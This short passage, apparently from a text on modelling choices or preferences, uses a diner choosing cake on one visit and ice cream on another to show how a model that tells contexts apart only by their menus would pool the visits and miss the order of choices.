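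When a priority is about a whole rule, the missing context is what happens in the other cases. For example, the diner wants cake on one visit and ice cream on the other. The menu is the same both times, so a model that distinguishes contexts only by their menus would pool the visits and score the desserts equally, unless it also tracked the order of the choices.
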